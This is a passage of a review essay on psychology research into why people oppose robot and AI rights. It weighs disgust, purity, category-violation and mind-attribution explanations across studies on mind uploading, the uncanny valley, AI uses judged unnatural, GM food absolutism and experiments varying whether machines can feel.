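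Sexual disgust again predicted condemnation of the implants, and so did the binding foundations, which do not measure purity separately. The sexual disgust result is more informative because it casts doubt on Laakasuo's explanation of the uploading findings. A person with a memory implant can still have children in the usual way, so the end of sexual reproduction cannot be why disgust-prone people object to the implants. Sexual disgust seems to be linked to opposition to enhancement more generally.

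### Whether the scientist survives

Participants seem to object to uploading because it mixes human and machine, but they might also have condemned the scientist because they thought he had died. Someone who doubts that a computer can be conscious may think he destroyed his brain and left only a program behind, even though in the story he wakes up. Her objection would then depend on whether she attributes a mind to the upload.

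Laakasuo and colleagues argue against this. In Study 2 they measured attitudes to suicide, because Rottman and colleagues had linked purity to condemnation of suicide. They report that people who condemn suicide were more approving of uploading, and infer that participants did not see uploading as a form of suicide. But by their own description, all four questionnaire items are favourable to suicide (one is that people should have the right to take their own lives), and high scores mean approval. If they scored the answers as described, the positive coefficient of 0.15 means that people who accept suicide also tend to accept uploading, the opposite of what they report. That would be natural if some participants thought the scientist had killed himself. The coefficient fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant when the model included the moral foundations.

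Their reading has some support, since people who were more afraid of death approved of uploading slightly more (0.15 points for each additional point of death anxiety). These people may have seen uploading as a way to avoid dying, which makes sense only if the scientist survives it.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* adds beliefs about the soul. It also has 1,007 participants, probably the same ones as in the 2021 study. People who believed in a soul or an afterlife, and who felt strongly that their existence matters, were the least likely to approve of uploading. They may think that the soul cannot follow the data into a computer, so the upload is an empty imitation, or that the soul does follow and the scientist has trapped it in the wrong place. The first objection is about whether the upload has a mind and the second is about categories, but both would produce the same score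 on an approval scale. The researchers could have separated them by asking whether the upload was conscious and whether it was still the scientist.

### The uncanny valley

Participants in these studies only read about machines, while research on the uncanny valley uses pictures and videos. In Mori's graph, people's affinity for a figure rises as it becomes more humanlike, from industrial robots through stuffed animals. It then drops steeply for figures that look almost human, such as a prosthetic hand, and rises again for a healthy person. Mori thought movement made the effect stronger, and he placed corpses in the valley and zombies, which move, at its bottom.

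MacDorman and Entezari showed 489 students at an American university videos of six figures: a robot vacuum cleaner, a mechanical humanoid, a horse trainer giving an interview, and three androids. One android protested when someone hurt its arm. Another told its creator how much it would miss him while wires showed through the open back of its skull. The researchers counted students as sensitive to the uncanny valley if they rated the androids as eerier and less warm than other students did. The table gives correlations between those ratings and some of the traits the researchers measured.

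| Trait | Eeriness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort at emotional contact with robots | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| Animal-reminder sensitivity | 0.34 | −0.21 |
| Belief that humans differ fundamentally from robots | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Anxiety | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| Religious fundamentalism | 0.12 | −0.24 |

This is weaker evidence than it seems that disgust-prone people recoil from humanlike machines. Animal-reminder sensitivity comes from a disgust questionnaire, but only three of the scale's eight items mention disgust, and MacDorman and Entezari think it probably measures fear as well. The items also resemble the videos. Someone bothered by a preserved human hand in a jar, or by a man taking out his glass eye, is unlikely to enjoy watching a talking head with a hole in it. She might react the same way to a wax model of an injury, which involves no machine.

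The belief that humans differ fundamentally from robots is a more direct measure of concern for the boundary between humans and machines. It is tied more closely to coldness than to eeriness, and its direct link to eeriness was small and not quite significant in a model that included the other traits (0.14, p = 0.066). People with this belief seem to lack warmth toward androids more than they find them eerie. Similarly, in the survey by Pauketat and Anthis, a lack of positive feeling toward AI predicted moral exclusion, but negative feeling did not.

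The evidence on disgust has since weakened. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley*, gave 124 people the Disgust Scale–Revised and asked how eerie and strange they found pictures of various faces. Disgust sensitivity predicted reactions to cartoon, sketched and computer-generated faces, some of which the researchers had distorted, but not to androids. A sample of 124 would be very likely to detect a true correlation of 0.34, so chance is not a convincing explanation for the android result. However, Diel and Lewis used still pictures, unlike the earlier study, and they suggest that its eeriness questionnaire may have favoured disgust because it included the word "repulsive".

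Fear of clowns predicted how uncanny people found the androids. Diel and Lewis think both reactions may come from a dislike of exaggerated human features. Clowns are human, so this dislike would have nothing to do with machines, and it fits Royzman and colleagues' finding that creepiness is closer to fear than to disgust. But the evidence was only moderately strong (p = 0.025), and the study tested five traits against many sets of stimuli.

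The category-violation explanation also suggests that people who like things clear-cut should find androids especially eerie. Lischetzke, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2017), in *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley*, tested this in two experiments, with 226 and 336 people, using images that blended robots into humans. They linked sensitivity to the uncanny valley with a need for structure, a preference for order and certainty. Diel and Lewis failed to replicate this for androids, although need for structure did predict unease at distorted places and voices. Aversion to broken geometric patterns, which they also measured, did not predict reactions to androids either.

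The way these studies define sensitivity is also a problem. *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity* (Burleigh, 2015) objects that group averages can hide how individuals respond. A dip in the average rating does not mean that each person's ratings dip. Someone who finds every android eerie because she finds every robot eerie shows no uncanny valley, but she would still raise the correlation.

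### Humanlike robots as a threat

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, gave almost exactly the category-violation explanation. Psychologists already knew that people defend their own group's distinctiveness when another group becomes too similar to it. Ferrari and colleagues proposed that humans react the same way to robots, so a robot that resembles us too closely seems to threaten what makes us human.

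In the first study, a robot's humanlike appearance, but not the mind people attributed to it, accounted for how much damage they thought it could cause. In the second, people judged androids the most threatening to the distinction between humans and robots, and this judgment accounted statistically for the greater damage they expected from androids. Researchers have since replicated the finding about distinctiveness with pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots.

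This is the best evidence so far that a blurred boundary bothers people, and it doesn't depend on disgust. It is weaker evidence of cause, because the researchers chose which robots people saw but could only measure how threatened they felt. Expecting androids to do harm might lead someone to say that they threaten the distinction between humans and robots. Gray and Wegner have argued that unease also has a source besides looks, since people find a machine unnerving when it seems able to feel.

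Expecting robots to cause damage is different from refusing them moral consideration. Pauketat and Anthis found no link between feeling that robots threaten human identity and excluding AI from moral standards, though their measure of threat was poor.

### From disliking a mixture to denying it rights

Participants in the uploading studies judged the scientist for what he did, but were not asked what anybody owes him afterwards, for example whether he still owns his house or whether a technician may delete him. People can condemn the creation of something and still protect it once it exists. Many who think human cloning is an outrage would be appalled if someone mistreated a cloned child.

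One of the Finnish items suggests that people can disapprove of an upload and still recognize it as a person. Participants rated whether the scientist should be punished for what he did. His body is lifeless by then, so only the upload could be punished. Anyone who thought about this and agreed with the item was treating a computer program as a person who can be held responsible for his actions. Most people grant a robot much less than that, probably because, unlike the upload, it was never human.

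Eeriness is an even poorer guide to rights. Diel and Lewis cite evidence that disgust-prone people react more strongly to disfigured faces, but few of those people would want to take the vote away from someone with a scarred face. Discomfort may still do some harm, since people are probably slower to campaign for someone they would rather not look at. A settled belief in equal rights limits that harm for humans, but robots have no such protection, so the same discomfort could affect their legal prospects more.

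A small change to the uploading experiments would show whether disgust is connected to opposition to rights or only to dislike of the technology. After the story, researchers could ask participants whether the uploaded scientist is conscious and whether it would be wrong to delete him against his will. They could then ask the same questions about a program that talks and behaves just as he does but was never human. If purity or sexual disgust predicted indifference to deletion among people who accept that the victim is conscious, disgust would be connected to opposition to rights. If purity-minded people condemned both the uploading and the deletion, their objection would be to the scientist's decision to upload himself, and they might quite reliably defend his rights afterward.

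## Judgments that AI uses are unnatural

The studies of robot brothels and mind uploading each used one story. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about a hundred things people might do with AI or to it, from drafting office emails to letting it launch nuclear bombs. They also asked whether each one is unnatural, which is fairly close to asking whether it is out of place in Douglas's sense.

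Half the items were about personal life and half about organisations. Each participant got twelve random items from one half, so about 70 people rated each item. They first ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Then they rated how acceptable the item was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The twenty items most relevant to robot rights were about how people treat AI, such as thanking it or shutting it down.

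### How five averages predict acceptability

For each item, Eriksson and colleagues worked out the share of raters who ticked each description, and put the five shares into an equation:

acceptability = a + b₁ × risk + b₂ × benefit + b₃ × dishonesty + b₄ × unnaturalness + b₅ × reduced accountability

To test whether the equation could predict new items, the researchers fitted it to 99 items, used it to predict the hundredth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every item. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% when the equation included only risk and benefit. The other three descriptions therefore improved the predictions considerably.

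Figures above 90% are rare in psychology, and the study's methods partly explain this one. Averaging over 70 people cancels out most individual quirks. The researchers also tested twelve descriptions in a pilot survey and kept the five that predicted best. A more serious problem is that someone who dislikes an item for any reason may tick every unflattering description.

One AI use can get a higher unnaturalness score than another only because more people oppose it. In a hypothetical example, 90% of people accept the first use and 10% accept the second. For each use, 80% of the people who reject it and 20% of the people who accept it call it unnatural. The first use then gets an unnaturalness score of 26% and the second gets 74%. This gap can make unnaturalness seem to explain why the second use is so unpopular, even though the rates among opponents and among supporters are the same for both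 uses.

Eriksson and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. For each item, they gave equal weight to the ratings of people who found it acceptable and the ratings of people who found it unacceptable, however many people were in each group. Under this test, both invented uses would score 50%, and the score would predict nothing. With the real items, the five descriptions still predicted 46.6% of the variation, slightly below the 50% threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance for their main analysis.

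The stricter figure is probably too low. If people oppose robot romance because it strikes them as unnatural, equal weighting removes part of a real influence. And when almost everyone rejects an item, the supporters' side of the score depends on a few people. The five descriptions therefore probably explain between 46.6% and 91.4% of the variation, though the data don't show where in that range the true figure is.

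### Robot romance, mergers and good manners

| Item | Acceptability (1–7) | Called it unnatural | Called it risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with an AI robot | 1.89 | 97% | 42% |
| Sex with an AI robot | 1.99 | 94% | 33% |
| Making an AI version of oneself to talk to others after one's death | 2.42 | 92% | 30% |
| Merging a pet with AI to make it more intelligent | 1.77 | 87% | 63% |
| Merging with AI to think better | 2.70 | 64% | 57% |
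| Merging with AI to regain abilities lost to injury or illness | 4.36 | 44% | 38% |
| Requiring staff to treat AI as courteously as colleagues | 4.45 | 65% | 6% |
| Deleting an AI companion that asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 | 54% | 15% |
| Shutting down an AI that claims consciousness and asks to continue | 5.24 | 38% | 29% |
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 19% | 0% |

People called romance with a robot unnatural more often than any other item. Nearly as many (91%) said the same of romance with an AI that has no body, so the machine's looks or touch can't be the main thing that bothers people. Large majorities also called it unnatural for a robot to deliver a baby (75%) or look after children (78%), and for people to rely on AI for spiritual guidance (73%). Concerns about purity often involve sex, birth, death and religion.

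The three mergers are harder to explain as category violations. All three physically join a living body to AI, but far fewer people called the merger unnatural when it restored a lost ability than when it improved someone's thinking. Koverola and colleagues had found the same leniency toward medical brain implants. People seem to excuse the mixture when its purpose is good, or perhaps they don't then see it as a mixture at all.

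Eriksson and colleagues fitted a separate equation for the twenty treatments of AI. The coefficient on unnaturalness was −2.74, meaning that predicted acceptability drops by 2.74 points when everyone, instead of nobody, calls a treatment unnatural. Hardly anyone thought the courtesy rule for staff was risky or dishonest, and the equation predicts an acceptability of 4.4 for it, close to the actual 4.45. If nobody had called the rule unnatural, the prediction would have been 6.2, about as high as for thanking an assistant. So people seem to have had almost no objection to the rule except that it felt unnatural, and that was not enough to make them reject it.

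Across these twenty treatments, the simple correlation between unnaturalness and acceptability, calculated from the published averages, is slightly positive, at about 0.14. People most firmly rejected treatments that involve deceit or force, but few thought deceit unnatural. Only 21% thought it unnatural for an organisation to exploit an AI's trust to extract information, which scored 2.22 for acceptability. About half thought it unnatural for an institution to respect an AI's requests about its working conditions, yet this scored 4.17. Unnaturalness alone is therefore a poor guide to which treatments people reject, and it counts against a treatment only in comparison with others that are similarly risky and dishonest.

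The same equation predicts ratings of 4.3 for shutting down the AI that claims consciousness and 4.2 for deleting the companion. The actual ratings were about a point and half a point higher, respectively, so people were more comfortable with ending an AI than their descriptions of the act would suggest. Eriksson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the public is polite to AI but still regards it as a tool under human control. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) likewise found that 85% of Americans wanted AI to be subservient to humans, although 64% said sentient AIs deserve respect.

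The mind-attribution explanation can account for the shutdown result at least as easily. The AI in the item *claims* to be conscious, and a participant who thinks the claim is false has no reason to object to the shutdown. Only about 17% of Americans in the Sentience Institute survey thought any current AI is sentient. Participants in the study by Eriksson and colleagues leaned slightly against treating an AI with humanlike intelligence as property to be bought, sold or discarded at will (3.65), which is some evidence against the idea that they regard it as just a tool.

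It is also unclear what people meant by "unnatural". More than half ticked it for deleting the companion, but some of them may have thought it unnatural for a program to beg for its life, which is nearly the opposite of objecting to its deletion. For the courtesy rule, they may have meant only "awkward". The word may also partly mean "unfamiliar", since almost nobody had experience of robot romance (average 1.05 on a scale starting at 1). People who had more experience of a use tended to find it more acceptable and less unnatural. That fits the idea that unease fades with exposure, but people who already find a use natural are also more likely to try it.

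### Why a pattern across items is not a pattern across people

Eriksson and colleagues asked participants about their age, gender, education, politics and experience with AI, but did not measure disgust sensitivity or purity. Their study therefore cannot show whether people who are easily disgusted see AI as unnatural and reject it for that reason.

Even if unnaturalness perfectly predicted which AI uses people find acceptable, we still wouldn't know whether disgust-prone people are less accepting. If everyone in the country rated the acceptability of robot romance a 2 and AI-drafted emails a 6, and called the first unnatural and the second natural, unnaturalness would predict acceptability perfectly. Disgust sensitivity would predict nothing, because everyone would give the same ratings. Conversely, disgust-prone people could rate every item a point lower than others do, and the ranking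 of the items would stay the same.

Differences between items made up 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The 91.4% applies only to that part, so the five averages account for roughly a third of the total variation (0.914 × 0.367 ≈ 0.34). The other two thirds include disagreement between people and noise, and would include any influence of disgust sensitivity on who opposes AI.

### Genetically modified food

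Unlike the AI study, research on genetically modified food measured disgust in the same people whose opposition it tried to explain. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) surveyed a sample of Americans chosen to match the population in age, gender and income. Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether they agreed with the statement "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The study classed opponents who agreed as absolutists. Psychologists also call such opposition consequence-insensitive, because changes in the expected consequences are not supposed to affect it.

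Of the 803 people who answered consistently, 64% were opposed, and 71% of the opponents were absolutists. Inbar, Scott and Rozin's *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* later found higher shares of opponents giving absolutist answers in Germany (87.4%) and France (93.1%).

Participants also read about people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Absolutists also scored higher on the Disgust Scale–Revised, about a third of a standard deviation above other opponents and 0.7 above supporters. That scale has no questions about modified food, so its results are harder to explain as people reporting disgust at whatever they condemn.

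By comparison, 72% of participants were absolutists about fishing methods that kill dolphins, but anger, not disgust, separated them from more moderate opponents. So disgust does not seem to accompany every firm moral view. Scott et al. suspect that modified food provokes disgust because people think of it as unnatural or contaminating. They also found that opposition to modified food, unlike attitudes to gay marriage, was not strongly tied to politics, and suggest that left and right both value naturalness, for different reasons. If objections to AI were of this kind, sexual conservatism would not predict them well, even though it may explain much of the opposition to robot brothels.

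Disgust sensitivity was a much weaker predictor than perceived risk of how strictly people wanted the law to restrict modified food. With perceived benefits and trust in institutions held constant, its standardised coefficient was 0.06, against 0.58 for perceived risk. Scott et al. reply that this understates the influence of disgust, because people who know little about a technology judge its risks by how they feel about it. When their model let disgust also affect perceived risk, the total effect of disgust rose to 0.18. The model assumes that disgust affects judgments of risk and not the other way round, which a single survey cannot establish.

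### What an absolute answer means

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, denied that these data contained any real absolutists. They argued that perceived risk was the best predictor of moral judgment even among the supposed absolutists, and that it accounted for 30 times more variation than disgust. They called the remaining absolutism "empty absolutism" because people had only agreed with a hypothetical statement.

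Their suspicion about the statement seems well founded. Suppose a woman believes that modified tomatoes cause cancer. A questionnaire asks whether she would ban them no matter how small the risks are, and she says yes because she doesn't accept that the risks are small. She counts as an absolutist, but good evidence that the tomatoes are safe might change her mind. Others may agree with the most strongly worded statement just to show that they are strongly opposed. Scott et al. themselves point out that many opponents probably eat modified corn and soya in packaged food, and that people often make exceptions to values they call absolute.

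Scott and co-authors replied that both of the critics' claims were false. The two sides may disagree partly because they are using the data to answer different questions. Perceived risk clearly predicts how much restriction people want better than disgust does, but the odds in that reply showed that disgust is better at separating absolutists from ordinary opponents. Both results can be true, though the second is only interesting if agreeing with the absolutist statement is meaningful, which Gray and Schein doubted.

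Royzman and colleagues, whose work linked absolutist opposition to feeling creeped out, raised a different doubt about wording. Ordinary people use "disgusted" for all sorts of dislike, while psychologists mean something closer to revulsion at putting a thing in one's mouth. A finding that influences policy could then arise, they warn, from "a sheer miscommunication between a researcher and a subject". Scott et al. had tried to avoid the word by asking some participants to choose between pictures of a disgusted and an angry face. In the four food stories, between 54% and 59% chose the disgusted one. But nobody could choose a frightened or worried face, so the results cannot rule out that people are really afraid. Inbar and Scott defended their account with new findings in 2018, and Royzman's team replied that people who think about modified food mostly feel worry and suspicion, with hardly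 any disgust. The evidence about creepiness favors Royzman's side.

Scott et al. ran a pilot study on whether arguments could change absolutists' minds. Of the participants who answered the questions straight away, 35% were absolutists, compared with 29% of those who first read ten arguments in favour of genetically modified food. The researchers treat this as a failure to persuade, but with 337 usable answers, the margin of error on the six-point difference is roughly ten points either way, so the arguments may have had no effect or converted many people. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) reports that opposition does respond to counterarguments if they address people's moral objections. An opponent who is unmoved by safety data might therefore still listen to someone who disputes that the food is unnatural.

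The corresponding absolutist about robot rights would be a voter who accepts that a household robot suffers but still opposes a law against torturing it. A survey could look for such people by asking whether they agree that robots should have no rights no matter how much they can feel. Many respondents would presumably agree because they are sure that robots feel nothing, just as the woman with the tomatoes agreed because she was sure of the danger. Their answers would seem to support the category-violation explanation, even though the rival explanation is the correct one for them.

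### AI as a moral issue

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues applied the absolutist questions to AI. They first analysed the moral language in American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024. Headlines moralised AI about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and the researchers reported that this moralisation surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Moral language in a headline may come from the journalist or from someone the journalist quotes, so the analysis is better evidence of how the press covers AI than of what readers think.

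The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of participants were opposed. Most of these opponents said they would stay opposed even if AI proved beneficial. They also tended to say that the amount of AI use does not affect how wrong it is, and that it would be wrong even in a society that approved of it. Scott et al. had used similar statements about modified food, and these answers are open to the same doubts. In an early version of the work, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for a fourth use.

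Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that a single underlying attitude best explained how strongly people moralised the different uses. Someone who objects morally to AI art will probably also object to AI companions and legal AI, even though these have little in common besides the AI. This is compatible with Eriksson and colleagues' finding of five fairly independent descriptions behind their ratings, because they were comparing items rather than people. For example, the same people can be harshest about both robot romance and biased training data even if the two are wrong for quite different reasons.

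The researchers take the single attitude to be a general moral sentiment, but it could have other sources. A person who distrusts AI companies has a practical reason to oppose all their products, and would show the same pattern. Disgust is another possible source, but the abstract mentions neither disgust nor purity, and it includes no findings on whether AI should have rights.

The attitude does seem to affect behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI was to their advantage. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This is better evidence of conviction than agreement with a hypothetical statement, because these people gave up an advantage. Habit may explain part of the difference, since people who moralise AI have probably had less practice with it.

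The moralisers mostly gave practical reasons for their views. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues think people came up with these reasons to justify a moral reaction they already had. A simpler possibility is that their practical reasons were the real ones, and that they overstated their certainty on the absolutist questions.

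## Experiments that vary what a machine can feel

If people oppose robot rights because they think machines feel nothing, learning that a machine feels should reduce their opposition. Surveys are a poor test of this, since people who already believe in robot feelings probably differ from everyone else in other ways too. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to read about a machine that feels or one that doesn't. The two groups then have, on average, the same disgust sensitivity, religion and politics, so a difference in their answers too large for chance must come from the description.

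*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) cites an experiment by Lee and co-authors in which participants gave robots more moral consideration when told that the robots could feel. Being told that the robots could think and reflect made no difference. The mind-attribution explanation predicts the first result. But people who give a machine more moral consideration may still not want the law to protect it.

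### Which machine it would be worse to harm

Ladak and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,163 Americans. On each of 13 screens, participants read descriptions of two artificial beings and chose the one that it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of eleven possible features, the same seven on every screen. A computer randomly set the level of each feature, such as whether the being expressed emotions "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent". This let the researchers estimate the effect of one feature averaged over all the others. Market researchers use the same design, called a conjoint experiment, to find out whether buyers care more about a phone's camera or its battery.

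| Feature | Compared with | How much more often participants chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | Not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Humanlike body | No body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | 12.2 |
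| Uses human language to a great extent | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | 10.6 |
| Runs a very complex program | Not complex at all | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | 8.4 |
| Exists for companionship | Entertainment, business or experiments | 11.5, 9.9 or 8.2 |
| Robotlike body | No body | 6.6 |

Ladak and colleagues described only how the machines behaved, never saying that they felt anything, because some people think machines cannot feel and would have rejected a description that said they did. The 22.1 points for emotion expression may therefore come partly from people who inferred real feelings and partly from people who just prefer an expressive machine.

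Mind attribution does not explain the whole ranking. Trying to avoid damage was the listed behavior closest to a sign of pain, yet it mattered less than cooperation, which a machine can show without feeling anything. Participants may not have read much into damage avoidance, since even a robot vacuum cleaner avoids falling down the stairs. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and give it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well.

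*Earning Their Rights!* (Schenk and Müller, 2025) studies which entities deserve moral rights, using survey data from a convenience sample and a large random sample in Switzerland. It considers both an AI's ontological properties (what kind of thing it is) and its social impact. If people think a machine must earn rights through its social impact, a useful robot might get them without feeling anything, while a robot that suffered but helped nobody might get none. Telling these people that a machine feels would then leave much of their opposition in place, even if they had no objection to blurring categories.

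The result for bodies doesn't fit the category-violation explanation well. Giving the AI a robotlike body rather than none added 6.6 points, and making the body humanlike added another 9.3. If people wanted to keep humans and machines distinct, the humanlike body should have made them less protective. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may simply favour whatever resembles them. They think it less likely that people took the humanlike body as a sign of a mind, because the descriptions already included other signs of mind. In a follow-up with 20 new participants, almost half explained their choices by features that made the AI seem more human.

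However, participants read the words "human-like physical body" and saw no picture, so they had no uncanny appearance to react to. The averages could also hide a reaction to particular combinations of features. For example, if a humanlike body made people much more protective of a machine that shows no emotion and slightly less protective of one that does, the average effect would still be positive. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check for this.

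Participants also had to choose one of the two machines every time. Someone who thinks harming either is no worse than breaking a toaster would still have picked one, perhaps the more humanlike. Participants therefore chose half of the machines overall, whatever they thought of robot rights. The experiment shows what makes people care more about one machine than another, but not how much opposition remains when a machine seems to feel.

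### Assaults on robots with and without minds

Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots*, describes four experiments by Grigoreva, Rottman and Tasimi, published in *Cognition*. In the first, 790 participants read about a sex robot that had humanlike agency, had humanlike feelings or was purely mechanical, and then judged someone who sexually assaulted it. Participants blamed the attacker more, and wanted more punishment, when the robot had humanlike agency or feelings. A second experiment, in which 389 people read a mock news article about a man and his sex robot, had the same result.

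Unlike Lee's participants, these people also gave extra protection to robots with agency. The type of offence may explain the difference, since a robot that makes its own decisions can refuse sex. In the first experiment, the robot's perceived vulnerability to harm and its perceived capacity to consent both statistically helped explain the harsher judgments. In the second, vulnerability accounted for all of the effect, which fits the mind-attribution explanation well.

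The third experiment varied the robot's function. The 532 participants blamed the attacker less when the robot was for sex than when it was for company. Some may have seen a sex robot as already degraded, which would be a concern about purity, but others may have thought that a machine built for sex can't be wronged by it. In the fourth experiment, 393 participants judged the attacker more leniently when the attacker had bought sex, and the purchase made more difference when the victim was a robot than a human. Ownership seems to weaken a robot's moral claims, and this obstacle to robot rights has little to do with feeling or disgust.

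Participants may also have been condemning the attacker's cruelty, as many viewers of the robot-abuse videos did, without thinking the robot had rights. The researchers warn that they may not have taken the stories as seriously as they would real assaults.

### Legal protection for an AI that feels

Martínez and Winter's *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* gives a better idea of how much opposition remains. It surveyed 1,061 American adults, chosen to be representative, about sentient AI and eight other groups. The questionnaire defined sentient AI as capable of feeling pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence". Participants rated how much the law should protect each group, from 0 to 100, and answered whether the group includes at least some "persons" and whether it should be able to sue in at least some cases. The table shows five of the nine groups.

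| Group | Desired protection | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-human animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

About two-thirds of participants did not endorse personhood for an AI that feels, counting those who said that it depends or that they didn't know enough. More than half did not endorse personhood for animals either, though few people doubt that animals feel. Much of the reluctance about AI may therefore have nothing to do with machines. A theory about machines has to explain the gap between animals and AI, which is about 15 percentage points for personhood and 13 for the right to sue.

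Participants also supported protection more than personhood. On average, they rated the level of protection sentient AI should have at 50, about twice the level they thought it had at the time (24), but 23 points below their rating for animals. If people cared only about feeling, and believed that the AI felt as much as an animal does, the ratings should have been much closer.

They may not have believed it. Take an invented case in which everyone who accepts that the AI feels treats it just like an animal, so that 48% of them endorse personhood. Of those who don't accept it, 10% endorse personhood. If 62% of participants accept the assumption, the overall figure is

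0.62 × 48% + 0.38 × 10% ≈ 34%

which is almost exactly what the survey found. In this case nobody minds the mixing of human and machine, and disbelief explains the whole gap. The survey did not ask participants whether they accepted the assumption, and it had no version about an AI that doesn't feel, so it cannot rule this out. Substratism or an objection to category violations could produce the same gap among people who all believed.

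### Whether people accept that a machine feels

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave 45 people a description of a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. In one version it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, in another it could plan ahead and control itself, and in a third it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. Participants then rated its capacity to feel from 1 to 5. The average was 4.53 for the third version and 1.03 for each of the other two.

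That is nearly complete agreement, but it may show only that people had read the description. Someone who has just read that a computer feels fear knows the expected answer when asked whether it can. She can agree without believing it, as she would agree that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.

Participants in a later study were less willing to believe that a robot could think and feel. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) had 391 German speakers and 617 Americans read about a robot described either as able to think and feel or as just following its programming. The Americans rated the mental capacities of the thinking and feeling version at 4.77 out of 7, less than a point above the midpoint, compared with 1.91 for the other. The rating averaged questions about feeling with questions about planning and self-control, so it may overstate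 how much they believed the robot could feel. The researchers also excluded 50 Americans who misidentified the version they had read. Most had probably not been paying attention, but a few may have been sceptics who refused to say that a robot had mental abilities.

A more searching question would be whether the robot really feels or only behaves as if it does. Many people might say that Ellix feels, because the story says so, and still be sure that any actual robot would be pretending. They would have no reason to change their minds about rights for actual robots. Nobody can stipulate what a real machine feels, so a lawmaker arguing for robot rights would have to rely on evidence such as a machine's claim to be conscious, and people were fairly comfortable with shutting down an AI that made that claim.

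### Unease at machines that feel

Gray and Wegner mainly wanted to know whether the supercomputer bothered people, so they asked participants to rate how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.27 for the version that could feel, 1.36 for the version that could plan and 1.22 for the ordinary one. The description did not give the computer a face or a humanlike body, so the uncanny valley as Mori described it cannot explain the difference.

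The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, which is more than four standard deviations, because only about 15 people read each version. But other experiments support the finding. In online experiments by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), people rated a feeling robot as eerier than a planning one, and a planning one as eerier than a robot that was only a tool. Grundke and colleagues gave their robot both abilities, which made it eerier by 0.98 standard deviations among the German speakers and 0.74 among the Americans. These effects are still large, although average eeriness stayed below the midpoint of the scale in both samples.

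Describing a machine as able to feel may therefore make it more disturbing while removing a common reason for denying it rights, and the two effects could cancel out. In the experiments on moral concern, though, sympathy seems to have outweighed unease, because people were more protective of robots that could feel, and those robots were presumably at least as disturbing as the Delta-Cray. None of these studies measured both unease and support for rights, so they do not show whether the people most disturbed by a feeling machine are the ones who would refuse to protect it.

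Gray and Wegner think that people see feeling as essential to humans and as something machines by nature lack, and that they become uneasy when something violates this expectation. In another of their experiments, participants saw a picture of a man and read a description of him. They found him more unnerving when he was described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than when he was described as normal (1.88) or as unable to plan or make goals (1.98). People therefore seem to be unnerved by a human who cannot feel as well as by a machine that can.

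This is very close to the category-violation explanation, with the capacity to feel as the boundary between human and machine, so the two explanations are harder to separate than they first appear. An opponent of robot rights who says that machines don't feel may be stating a factual belief that evidence could change. Or he may be saying what he thinks a machine *is*, in which case a machine that felt would strike him as something that should not exist. Both kinds of opponent would get the same score on a questionnaire about mind attribution.

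The unease may still have little to do with disgust. All three questions were about feeling uneasy, unnerved or creeped out, which may be closer to fear. If concern for purity were behind the reaction, one would also expect religion to have a clear role, but it does not. In Grundke and colleagues' German-speaking sample, more religious people found both versions of the robot somewhat eerier, but among the Americans they did not. Religious people did not react more strongly to the robot's having a mind in either sample. For each standard deviation of religiosity, the extra effect was 0.06 points among the German speakers and −0.09 among the Americans, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way.

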